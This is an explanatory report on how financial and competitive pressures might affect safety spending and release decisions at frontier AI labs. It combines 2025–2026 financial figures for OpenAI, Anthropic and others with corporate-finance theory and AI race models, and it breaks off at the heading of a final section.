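# How financial pressure affects safety spending and release decisions at frontier AI labs

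## How frontier labs are financed and what counts as financial pressure

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They earn money from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and from selling other businesses access to their models. They also decide how thoroughly to test a model for dangerous behaviour, which uses to forbid, and when to release it. Because a lab spends billions of dollars before it earns the money back from customers, financial pressure might push it to test less, forbid fewer uses and release sooner. The need for money might also lead to more safety work, since revenue pays for safety researchers and the computers they use.

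Financial pressure here means any need for money that could change a decision. To judge whether it has changed one, we need to know roughly where the labs' money comes from and what they owe.

### Spending before revenue

A lab must pay to develop a model before it can sell it. After a long run of smaller experiments, training occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Each answer the finished model gives then uses more computing time. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited documents that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent about $34 billion. Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue. Of that, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, which Zitron takes to be mostly payment for training. Anthropic's spending on computing also exceeded its revenue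 in 2025, at $7.33 billion against nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

Data centres take years to build and connect to the grid, and suppliers want long contracts in return, so a lab has to estimate its customers' demand far in advance. If it overestimates, it pays for idle machines, and if it underestimates, it may have to buy extra capacity at higher prices. When demand for Claude exceeded the capacity Anthropic had under contract, the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those of its long contracts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

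Labs cover the gap in several ways. The simplest is to sell shares, known as equity financing. The company never has to repay the money, but investors buy the shares in the hope that they will rise in value. OpenAI's largest round stood at $110 billion in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The round reached $122 billion in March. Labs can also issue convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares instead of being repaid in cash. Anthropic had $6.2 billion of these notes outstanding to Amazon at the end of June and may issue another $77 billion to Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). It also has an ordinary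 $15 billion credit line from a group of banks.

Much of the rest is leasing. A company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to the lab, while Broadcom agrees to cover part of any losses to the lenders. One such arrangement for Anthropic raised $35 billion, and in October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another. Anthropic is not the borrower in these deals, but it owes rent for years, so its position is closer to a borrower's than the legal form suggests.

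### Why Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss was not cash burn

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. About $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded sales, was only $693 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*.

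Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may later exchange the loan for a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion on the day of the deal. If the company does well and its shares triple in value, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion. The company must then record the extra $2 billion as a loss if it carries the loan at its current value. This loss involves no cash payment, and it grows as investors value the company more highly.

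Cash burn, the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in over a period, is a better guide to whether the company is running short of money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used up less than $10 billion since its founding in 2021.

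OpenAI's accounts need the same careful reading, but they suggest greater financial strain. Its 2025 net loss, after deducting other holders' share, was $38.5 billion, which includes a $41.55 billion revaluation connected with its conversion to a for-profit company. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, puts the loss without that revaluation at about $8 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the operating loss of $20.92 billion, which also excludes the revaluation. Losses have since grown. Financial Express (2026) reports an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and $12.3 billion on $6.7 billion in the second. These losses include shares paid to staff, which use no cash, so they overstate OpenAI's cash burn by an amount it has not disclosed.

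### Positions in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which made it the first frontier lab to list on its own. Early reports put the proceeds of the share sale at about $81 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, added a private sale of $26 billion to business partners. The underwriting banks then exercised their option to buy a further 147 million shares. In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) put the public offering at $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees. OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027.

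The other three labs belong to larger companies. xAI merged with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which listed in June. Google and Meta pay for AI out of businesses that were profitable long before it, chiefly advertising, but both have also sought money from outside investors. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion, partly to strengthen its AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Meta was seeking up to $95 billion in new equity by late October, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new round in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*.

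| Lab | Main source of money | Latest results | Reserves or recent fundraising | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private investors | 2025: revenue $13.1bn, operating loss $20.9bn. First half of 2026: revenue $12.4bn, operating loss $21.6bn | $122bn raised in March 2026; $11bn in November, from a round of up to $20bn | Zitron; Financial Express; Hindustan Times |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, business partners, chip leases | First half of 2026: revenue $16.3bn, operating loss $0.7bn. Third quarter: revenue about $17bn, operating loss $0.6bn | $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments at 30 June; $117.6bn from the November share sales, before fees | IBTimes UK; Infobae; thezvi; Anthropic |
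| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | Part of SpaceX's accounts | SpaceX raised $75bn in its base offering in June and sold $25bn of bonds | Mascarenhas and Lipschultz; The Business Times |
| Google DeepMind | Google's other businesses | Part of the parent's accounts | Google's plan to raise $80bn | Axios |
| Meta | Meta's other businesses | Part of Meta's accounts | Up to $95bn of equity sought | *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* |

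### Four pressures, and the decisions they might change

The most familiar kind of financial pressure is a shortage of cash to pay bills, and it grows as a company's balance falls. None of these companies looked close to running out of money in late 2026. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told employees in August that the March round "gives us flexibility", despite the quarterly losses.

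An approaching fundraise can put pressure on a company even when it has plenty of cash. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. After AI shares fell, it reduced the round to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A company in such talks has a reason to show strong sales or a new model by a particular date, regardless of how safety testing is going. The pressure should ease once the company has raised the money.

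Fixed obligations, which are payments a lab has promised to make regardless of its sales, last much longer. The most important are compute commitments, long contracts for computing capacity that the lab often has to pay for even if it goes unused.

Shareholders expect growth every quarter. OpenAI's investors had hoped it would gain on Anthropic, and they were disappointed when its losses rose faster than its revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic now has public shareholders, although its founders keep a majority of the votes on most matters. The fund manager Bill Gunderson said of Anthropic in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, "They've got to get to profitability soon."

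Competitive pressure, the fear of losing users, staff or a technical lead to a rival, differs from financial pressure because a lab can face it without needing money. Google could rush out a model because OpenAI had just released one, even if it had no trouble covering its costs. A rough test is whether a lab would have made the same decision if its costs were already covered for the next ten years. In practice the two pressures are hard to separate. Investors pay more for the lab that seems to be ahead, so losing the lead soon becomes a financial problem too. The distinction still matters because more capital relieves financial pressure but may not reduce competitive pressure at all.

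Financial pressure could affect four kinds of decision. The most obvious is release timing, because an earlier launch brings in revenue sooner. The second is content rules, which determine what a model may produce, such as sexual material. Looser rules may attract more paying customers. The third is product design for engagement, meaning features that bring people back more often or keep them talking longer. The fourth is the safety budget, which covers the staff, money and computing time a lab devotes to studying and limiting harm. Chips running safety tests can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time.

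The temptation probably depends on how a lab earns its money. Usage-based sales brought in 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Jacobs reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only about 50 million subscribers. OpenAI therefore has more to gain from turning casual users into regular ones, while Anthropic gains most when businesses use Claude for more of their work.

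### What Anthropic owes for computing

OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so the fullest public account of a stand-alone lab's obligations comes from Anthropic. Even so, reported totals for Anthropic's obligations ranged from about $450 billion to $900 billion within a few weeks.

The Wall Street Journal gave the lowest figure, counting cloud computing agreements of seven to ten years in a draft prospectus. Reuters, also using a confidential draft, put the total at $518 billion with six partners on 29 September, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. That total includes about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom. It also includes up to $84.5 billion for capacity from xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel at 90 days' notice. About 80 percent of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

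According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combined $417 billion in signed agreements with $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that Anthropic had reserved for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic blacked out the total in the prospectus that became public on 26 October. MarketWatch added up the separate deals and reached as much as $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) says that sum should not be read as a fixed liability, because it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

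On 2 November, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in contracts and leases running to 2045, and eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. Part of the increase since September came from new commitments. The agreements with SpaceX's AI unit had grown to as much as $120.5 billion, Google's minimum had risen from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and Microsoft's had risen from $31.4 billion to at least $44.9 billion. Another part came from including smaller suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda, that were not among the six partners Reuters counted. The agreements with these smaller suppliers total about $86 billion.

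The official total needs two adjustments to reflect what Anthropic must pay. Some $213.8 billion of the 2 November figure was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves about $680 billion on firmer terms. The total also omits the $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

Financial pressure on Anthropic depends more on when its payments fall due than on their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its revenue would be if sales stayed at the level of the third quarter of 2026. It can pay this from the roughly $132 billion it held at the end of September 2026 and the proceeds of its listing. But on the 2 November figures, about $378 billion more falls due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of roughly $116 billion a year. Anthropic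 could use savings to cover the shortfall for a time, and it could end some of the contracts. Beyond that, it needs much higher sales or new money from investors who expect them.

Sales on that scale are plausible for a company whose revenue grew by 47 percent in a single quarter, though that was down from 144 percent the quarter before. But some of its financing becomes more expensive if growth disappoints. The notes that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent if it misses agreed revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could also make a large part of its chip lease payable at once. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, described the company in The Business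 Times as having "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". Even a lab that holds more cash than it has ever spent can depend on fast growth to meet its commitments to suppliers.

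## Why a company close to failure may take larger risks

If sales at OpenAI or Anthropic stopped growing, the company would still owe its suppliers for years of computing. Economists have long studied how such obligations change the choices of a company's owners, mostly at banks, factories and power stations. Their theories predict that owners with little to lose will accept gambles they would have refused when the company was healthy. At a frontier lab, such a gamble might be releasing a model before the safety team has finished testing it.

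### Risk-shifting

Shareholders have limited liability. If the company fails, they lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors can't pursue them for the rest. Their possible gains have no such limit. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave the classic account of how this affects risk-taking in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They argued that no one would lend $100 million to a business in which the entrepreneur had invested $10,000, because he would favour projects with huge payoffs and poor odds, a behaviour economists call risk-shifting. He would keep most of the gains if a project succeeded, while the lenders would bear most of the losses if it failed.

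A hypothetical lab can either delay a model for more testing or release it now. If it delays, the lab will certainly be worth 100. If it releases now, the lab will be worth 160 if the launch goes well and 20 if it goes badly, with equal chances. The average is 90, so delay is better for the lab as a whole. But the lab must pay its creditors before its owners get anything. The table shows how the two groups fare.

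| | Lab's total value | Owners, if the lab owes 90 | Creditors, if the lab owes 90 | Owners, if the lab owes 10 | Creditors, if the lab owes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Release | 160 or 20 (average 90) | 70 or 0 (average 35) | 90 or 20 (average 55) | 150 or 10 (average 80) | 10 |

When the lab owes 90, releasing gains its owners 25 on average and loses its creditors 35, so it destroys 10 of value overall. When the lab owes only 10, the creditors are repaid either way, so the owners bear the whole loss from a bad launch and prefer to wait. With these numbers, the owners prefer to release once the lab owes more than 40, even though a lab worth 100 is then still far from insolvency.

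Jensen and Meckling explained the pattern by comparing shares to a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. The owners of a company in debt can in effect buy it back from its lenders by repaying them, and will do so only if the company is worth more than the debt. An option becomes more valuable when the price of the asset varies more, because the holder profits if the price is high and can decline to buy if it is low. An owner can therefore gain by promising lenders a steady project, taking their money, and then switching to a more volatile project with the same average payoff.

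If lenders expect the owner to take larger risks after borrowing, they offer less money for the same promised repayment, which gives him a reason to accept contract terms that limit what he can do later. Such terms work best for things a lender can check. A lender can easily find out whether a lab has paid its rent, but would struggle to judge whether it has tested a model enough.

### Gambling for resurrection

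Suppose the same lab owes 120. If it delays, the creditors take the full 100 and the owners get nothing. If it releases, the owners have an even chance of getting 40. Rather than delay, they would even choose a launch with a 5 percent chance of making the lab worth 160 and a 95 percent chance of making it worthless. The lab would be worth only 8 on average after that launch, but the owners would get 2 on average, compared with nothing if they delayed. Economists call this extreme form of risk-shifting "gambling for resurrection".

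The idea is best known from banking. During the 1980s, US regulators allowed many insolvent savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, to stay open. Kane (1987), in *Dangers of Capital Forbearance*, called them "zombies" and blamed Congress and the agency that insured their deposits. Because of that insurance, depositors had little reason to withdraw their money from a failing institution. An ordinary insolvent company usually can't gamble for long, because its lenders and suppliers cut it off. However, *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* presents evidence that distressed banks tend to reduce their risks.

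### Debt overhang

A company in trouble may also refuse to pay for useful precautions. Myers (1976) showed why in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. Suppose a project costs 10 and produces something worth 25. If the company has no debts, its owners gain 15 and go ahead. But if it must pay 20 of the proceeds to existing creditors, the owners would spend 10 to receive 5, so they refuse, even though the project is worth more than it costs.

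Under Myers's rule, the owners of a debt-free company invest when V > I, where V is the project's value and I is its cost. If the company owes creditors a payment P that falls due after the decision, the owners invest only when V > I + P. They therefore reject projects whose value lies between I and I + P, even though those projects are worth more than they cost. This problem is now called debt overhang.

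Myers counted maintenance, research, and the recruiting and training of staff as investments, along with new factories, since a company can cut back on any of them. A lab can cut back on safety testing in the same way. If testing mainly prevents a failure that would leave creditors unpaid, the owners of a distressed lab pay its full cost and receive little of the benefit. The creditors can't easily solve this with a contract that requires the lab to make every worthwhile investment, because managers estimate what an investment is worth and can always produce a pessimistic estimate.

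Risk-shifting and debt overhang can have opposite effects. A distressed lab's owners might support a huge, speculative training run if they could fund it with money that would otherwise go to creditors, but reject it if they had to put in new money of their own. Both theories predict that a distressed company will do too little safety work, because that work costs money and makes outcomes less extreme.

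### Harms larger than the company can pay for

The losses described so far fall on creditors, who chose to deal with the company. An AI model could also injure people who had no dealings with it. Courts can order a company to compensate them, but it can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. For that person, the threat of a $100,000 judgment is no worse than the threat of a $30,000 one. Similarly, a utility with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

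Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident would cause. Society does best when x + p(x)L is as small as possible. A company with assets A, smaller than L, can lose only A, so it tries to minimise x + p(x)A. It stops spending when another dollar of care no longer reduces its own expected loss by a dollar. If the harm is 50 times the company's assets, that next dollar would still reduce the total expected harm by about $50.

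Shavell found that how much care a company takes depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any accident it causes. Companies with very few assets then take no care, and above that level care rises with assets. A negligence rule works better because a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Taking proper care removes the liability entirely, so it is worthwhile even for some companies that couldn't pay for the full harm.

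Companies with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay. Governments could require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements can exclude companies that have few assets but ought to operate, and that insurance weakens the incentive to take care when insurers can't observe precautions. An insurer would probably find it hard to judge how well a lab had tested a new kind of model.

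Shavell's result has exceptions. Under some conditions, a company that can't pay for the harm it causes takes too much care, for instance because victims could have claimed the money it spends on precautions. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen when precautions reduce only the size of the harm and not its probability.

Changing the lab's odds shows how harm to outsiders differs from financial distress. Suppose delay still leaves the lab worth 100. Releasing now leaves it worth 130 with 90 percent probability and 20 with 10 percent probability, an average of 119. But in the bad case, people outside the lab suffer harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the total expected value of releasing is only 19.

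Even the lab that owes just 10 will release if it doesn't have to pay for the harm, because its owners expect 109 from releasing and 90 from delaying. A lab with no debts would make the same choice. The harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company and its contracts, and it distorts the decisions of rich and poor labs alike. Selling more shares to pay off debts would make a lab more cautious in the first example, but it would not change the decision in this one.

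Legal liability helps only if the lab has enough to lose. Suppose a debt-free lab must compensate the victims. In the bad case it loses its remaining 20, so a release is worth 117 to its owners on average, still more than the 100 from delaying. If the lab had more than 170 of other assets that the victims could claim, delay would become the better choice. Wealth can therefore make a lab more careful, if courts would make it pay.

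### Franchise value

Owners who have valuable future profits to protect may avoid gambles even when the company owes a great deal. Economists call those future profits the franchise value, or for banks the charter value, because a bank loses them if regulators close it. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that American banks ran into serious trouble in the 1980s because growing competition had made their charters less valuable, and they responded by taking more risk and holding less capital. In a working paper with the same title, he tested this on 85 large banking companies over the period from 1970 to 1986.

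The lab in the first example owes 90. Its owners might also expect future profits worth 60 to them, which they would lose if the lab failed to pay its debts. Delaying would then give them 70. Releasing would give them 130 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 65, so they would now choose to delay even though the lab is just as heavily indebted. In a later model of banking, from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, a closer threat of failure can itself make a bank more prudent, although competition still makes banks less stable overall.

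A frontier lab has a valuable business to protect. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, Hindustan Times reports, and investors valued OpenAI at nearly as much in its November round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily understand and control, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a dangerous failure would cost Anthropic sales as well as harm others.

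Most of that value depends on the labs' future sales. If a rival released a much better model or demand fell short of expectations, a large part of it could disappear within months. A lab's owners would then have the least franchise value to lose when they were most tempted to gamble. Myers made the related argument that a company can borrow much less against opportunities for future growth than against assets it already has.

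### How well the theories fit frontier labs

The labs' reliance on shares weakens the case for risk-shifting, because shareholders who have put in tens of billions of dollars bear the first losses from a bad launch. When OpenAI closed its $122 billion round in March 2026, it had a credit line of about $4.7 billion that it hadn't drawn on, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. Much of Anthropic's debt is in convertible notes, which thezvi treats as already converted because converting at the current share price would benefit their holders. thezvi puts the credit rating of Anthropic's bonds at BB+, one notch below investment grade, which suggests some risk of default but nothing close to imminent failure.

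However, equity can come with conditions that encourage haste. Of the $50 billion that Amazon promised OpenAI in February 2026, $35 billion depended on conditions that OpenAI didn't describe. These reportedly required the company to go public or achieve "artificial general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). Tying money to a milestone gives a company a financial reason to reach it and makes delay more expensive.

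Compute commitments resemble debt more closely, although the lab gets computing capacity in return for its payments. If a lab owes $10 billion for a year's capacity and that capacity is worth $10 billion to it, the contract costs the lab's owners nothing on balance. If demand for AI falls and the capacity is worth only $4 billion, the other $6 billion is much like debt, so these commitments are most burdensome when sales are weak.

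Commitments to pay for future computing capacity also make it harder to cut costs. Anthropic spent only $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training and research, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A company in difficulty would normally cut research first, but Anthropic must pay for much of its future capacity even if it trains nothing. This could help safety testing, because a lab gives up very little by running tests on idle chips that it has to pay for anyway.

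### Who would bear the losses

Other companies have done much of the borrowing for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Backers Could Rack Up $100 Billion in Debt*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by November 2025 SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave had borrowed at least $30 billion to invest in OpenAI or build its data centres. Other partners depended on their OpenAI contracts to repay about $28 billion, and banks were discussing a further $38 billion in loans. A senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as finding ways to "leverage other people's balance sheets".

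Oracle, a software company that also rents out data centres, has the most to lose. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in customer contracts, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. The rating agency S&P cut Oracle to one notch above junk status and warned that Oracle would struggle to fill its data centres if OpenAI collapsed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use more of any spare capacity themselves. In December 2026 a judge in Manhattan refused to dismiss a lawsuit by bondholders who accuse Oracle of hiding its dependence on OpenAI (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk*).

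Jensen and Meckling expected lenders to charge more when they saw this kind of risk, and lenders have begun to do so. Insurance against an Oracle default cost about 3 percent of the insured sum per year in mid-November, up from less than 0.6 percent a year earlier, according to Dubitsky's *AI Patient Zero* (2026). But Oracle bears the higher cost first. Dubitsky, a critic who thinks Oracle's official rating is far too generous, describes OpenAI as "renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". OpenAI is affected only when suppliers raise their prices or refuse to build more, so the market restrains it less than it would an ordinary borrower.

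A government rescue would weaken the restraint further. *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?* recounts that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, once suggested that the US government might guarantee debt for the company's computing. She soon said she had misspoken, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company didn't want guarantees. If lenders expected a rescue anyway, they would have less reason to worry about how OpenAI behaved, much like depositors in an insured bank.

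Some suppliers are also shareholders, such as Google and Amazon, which have invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. A gamble that helped them as owners could hurt them as creditors, so they have more reason than an ordinary shareholder to prefer caution. But their shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so they would have to press for caution as suppliers or lenders.

Staff also have mixed incentives. OpenAI's pay in shares came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. An employee could lose both her job and most of her savings if one lab failed, whereas an investment fund can spread its money over hundreds of companies. That should make employees more cautious than outside shareholders, at least until their shares are worth so little that only a big success could restore their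 value. Each of Anthropic's founders, by contrast, planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so none of them would be ruined if the company failed.

### Which labs are close to distress

None of the five labs met the conditions for gambling for resurrection in late 2026. Google, Meta and xAI have other businesses to support them, and Anthropic has large cash reserves. Anthropic also made a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. If its growth stalled while its large computing payments of 2028 to 2030 fell due, its finances could be much weaker.

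OpenAI is the closest to meeting the conditions. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reports that its revenue rose by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but that it made an operating loss of $10.9 billion before the cost of paying staff in shares. If that loss is a fair guide to the cash it used, the $15 billion it had raised by then in its latest round would last about four months, and the $122 billion from March would last nearly three years. OpenAI had also signed computing deals worth $1.4 trillion over eight years by late 2025, according to PYMNTS, but it hasn't published how much of that it must pay regardless of use. It can carry on as long as investors keep buying its shares, as they were still doing in November. Its owners aren't desperate, because the company is still so valuable.

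Writers who apply these ideas to AI labs write mostly about money. Dubitsky asks what would happen to Oracle's lenders, and *Has OpenAI become too big to fail?* discusses whether taxpayers would have to step in. Mowshowitz comes closer to safety in thezvi, where he compares Anthropic's shares with its bonds and says that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

His joke describes an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic could pay for a harm of a few billion dollars out of its savings, and Google could pay for a much larger one. But neither could compensate the victims of a disaster that killed millions of people, so even the richest lab is judgment-proof for harms on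 that scale.

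## How competition can lower safety even when money is plentiful

Even a lab with Google's profits may rush a release because it fears losing customers to a rival. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Economists and AI researchers have modeled this problem mathematically as a race. In most of these models, developers never run short of money but still take too few precautions.

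### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

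A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If another team wins safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Companies can have high enmity in this sense without disliking each other, since a lab may expect to lose most of its business if a rival wins.

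Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the other team has 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.1. The trailing team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.5, and winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the trailing team would cut its precautions and overtake the leader.

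To stay ahead, the leader must lower its safety to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.3. The trailing team could now win only with a safety level below 0.3, but it gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing, so it has no reason to try. The leader wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster, although it would have taken full precautions without a rival.

In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead in this example shrank from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 80 percent. If instead the lead stayed at 0.3 and enmity fell to 0.3, the leader would be completely safe. Money isn't part of the calculation, so giving both teams more of it would change nothing unless it altered the gap between them or what each stood to lose.

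### The number of rivals and what they know

The danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know about each other. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
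| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because they can tell when cutting precautions would help them. A team that knows it is weak can tell that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. Two teams that know they are close can each see that a little extra speed would decide the race.

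Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

Later models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But in Polborn's earlier *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and adding more makes each one less reckless. A merger between two labs could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which model is closer to the truth.

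### When customers, courts and regulators reward safety

In many industries, companies that take too few precautions lose money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI at the time, explains why. Customers will pay more for products they can tell are safer. A company that sells a dangerous product damages its reputation and may also face lawsuits and new regulation. The paper gives these incentives as the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't usually race to the bottom on safety.

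Market incentives to make products safe are probably weaker for AI. Customers can't inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and even its developers may misjudge how dangerous it is. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that works poorly if the first accident is catastrophic. Many victims may also never have bought the product. Microsoft, for instance, called for regulation of facial recognition because buyers could use it to suppress political speech. Without liability or regulation, a company might find that safeguards against such uses cost more than they earned.

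Competition can reduce safety even where these incentives work. If one company moves money from testing to development, it improves its position relative to the others, which gives them a reason to do the same. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are much as before, but their products are more dangerous. This is a collective action problem because each company expects to gain by taking less care, even though every company would be better off if they all took more.

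### How safer techniques can lead to riskier releases

Suppose a lab can release a modest model with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 percent chance. If nothing goes wrong, the modest model would earn 60 and the powerful one 70, because the powerful one would take more customers from a rival. A disaster would leave the lab with nothing. On average, the modest model would earn 58.8 and the powerful one 56, so the lab chooses the modest one.

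Researchers then find a technique that halves both risks. The modest model is now worth 59.4 and the powerful one 63, so the lab switches to the powerful model. The chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 percent, even though each model is now safer. Taking bigger risks because an activity has become safer is called risk compensation.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. If the competitors are not already deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer can encourage their use. This risk compensation can weaken or reverse the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies a related model to AI companies and describes a net increase in risk as highly unlikely in practice, because it requires restrictive assumptions. Companies could more easily cancel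 the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough by building more powerful systems. If they already build the most powerful systems they can, the breakthrough does reduce the danger, because they have no riskier version to switch to.

A lab's safety budget therefore doesn't fully show how careful it is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares extra safety work with slower development in a model of three competing labs. When each lab uses half of its computing to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Raising every lab's safety share to 25 percent reduces that chance to 53.6 percent. A shared limit on research into more capable models reduces it to 4.1 percent by lengthening the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69.

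These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to use half their computing power for research.

### Whether more money would help

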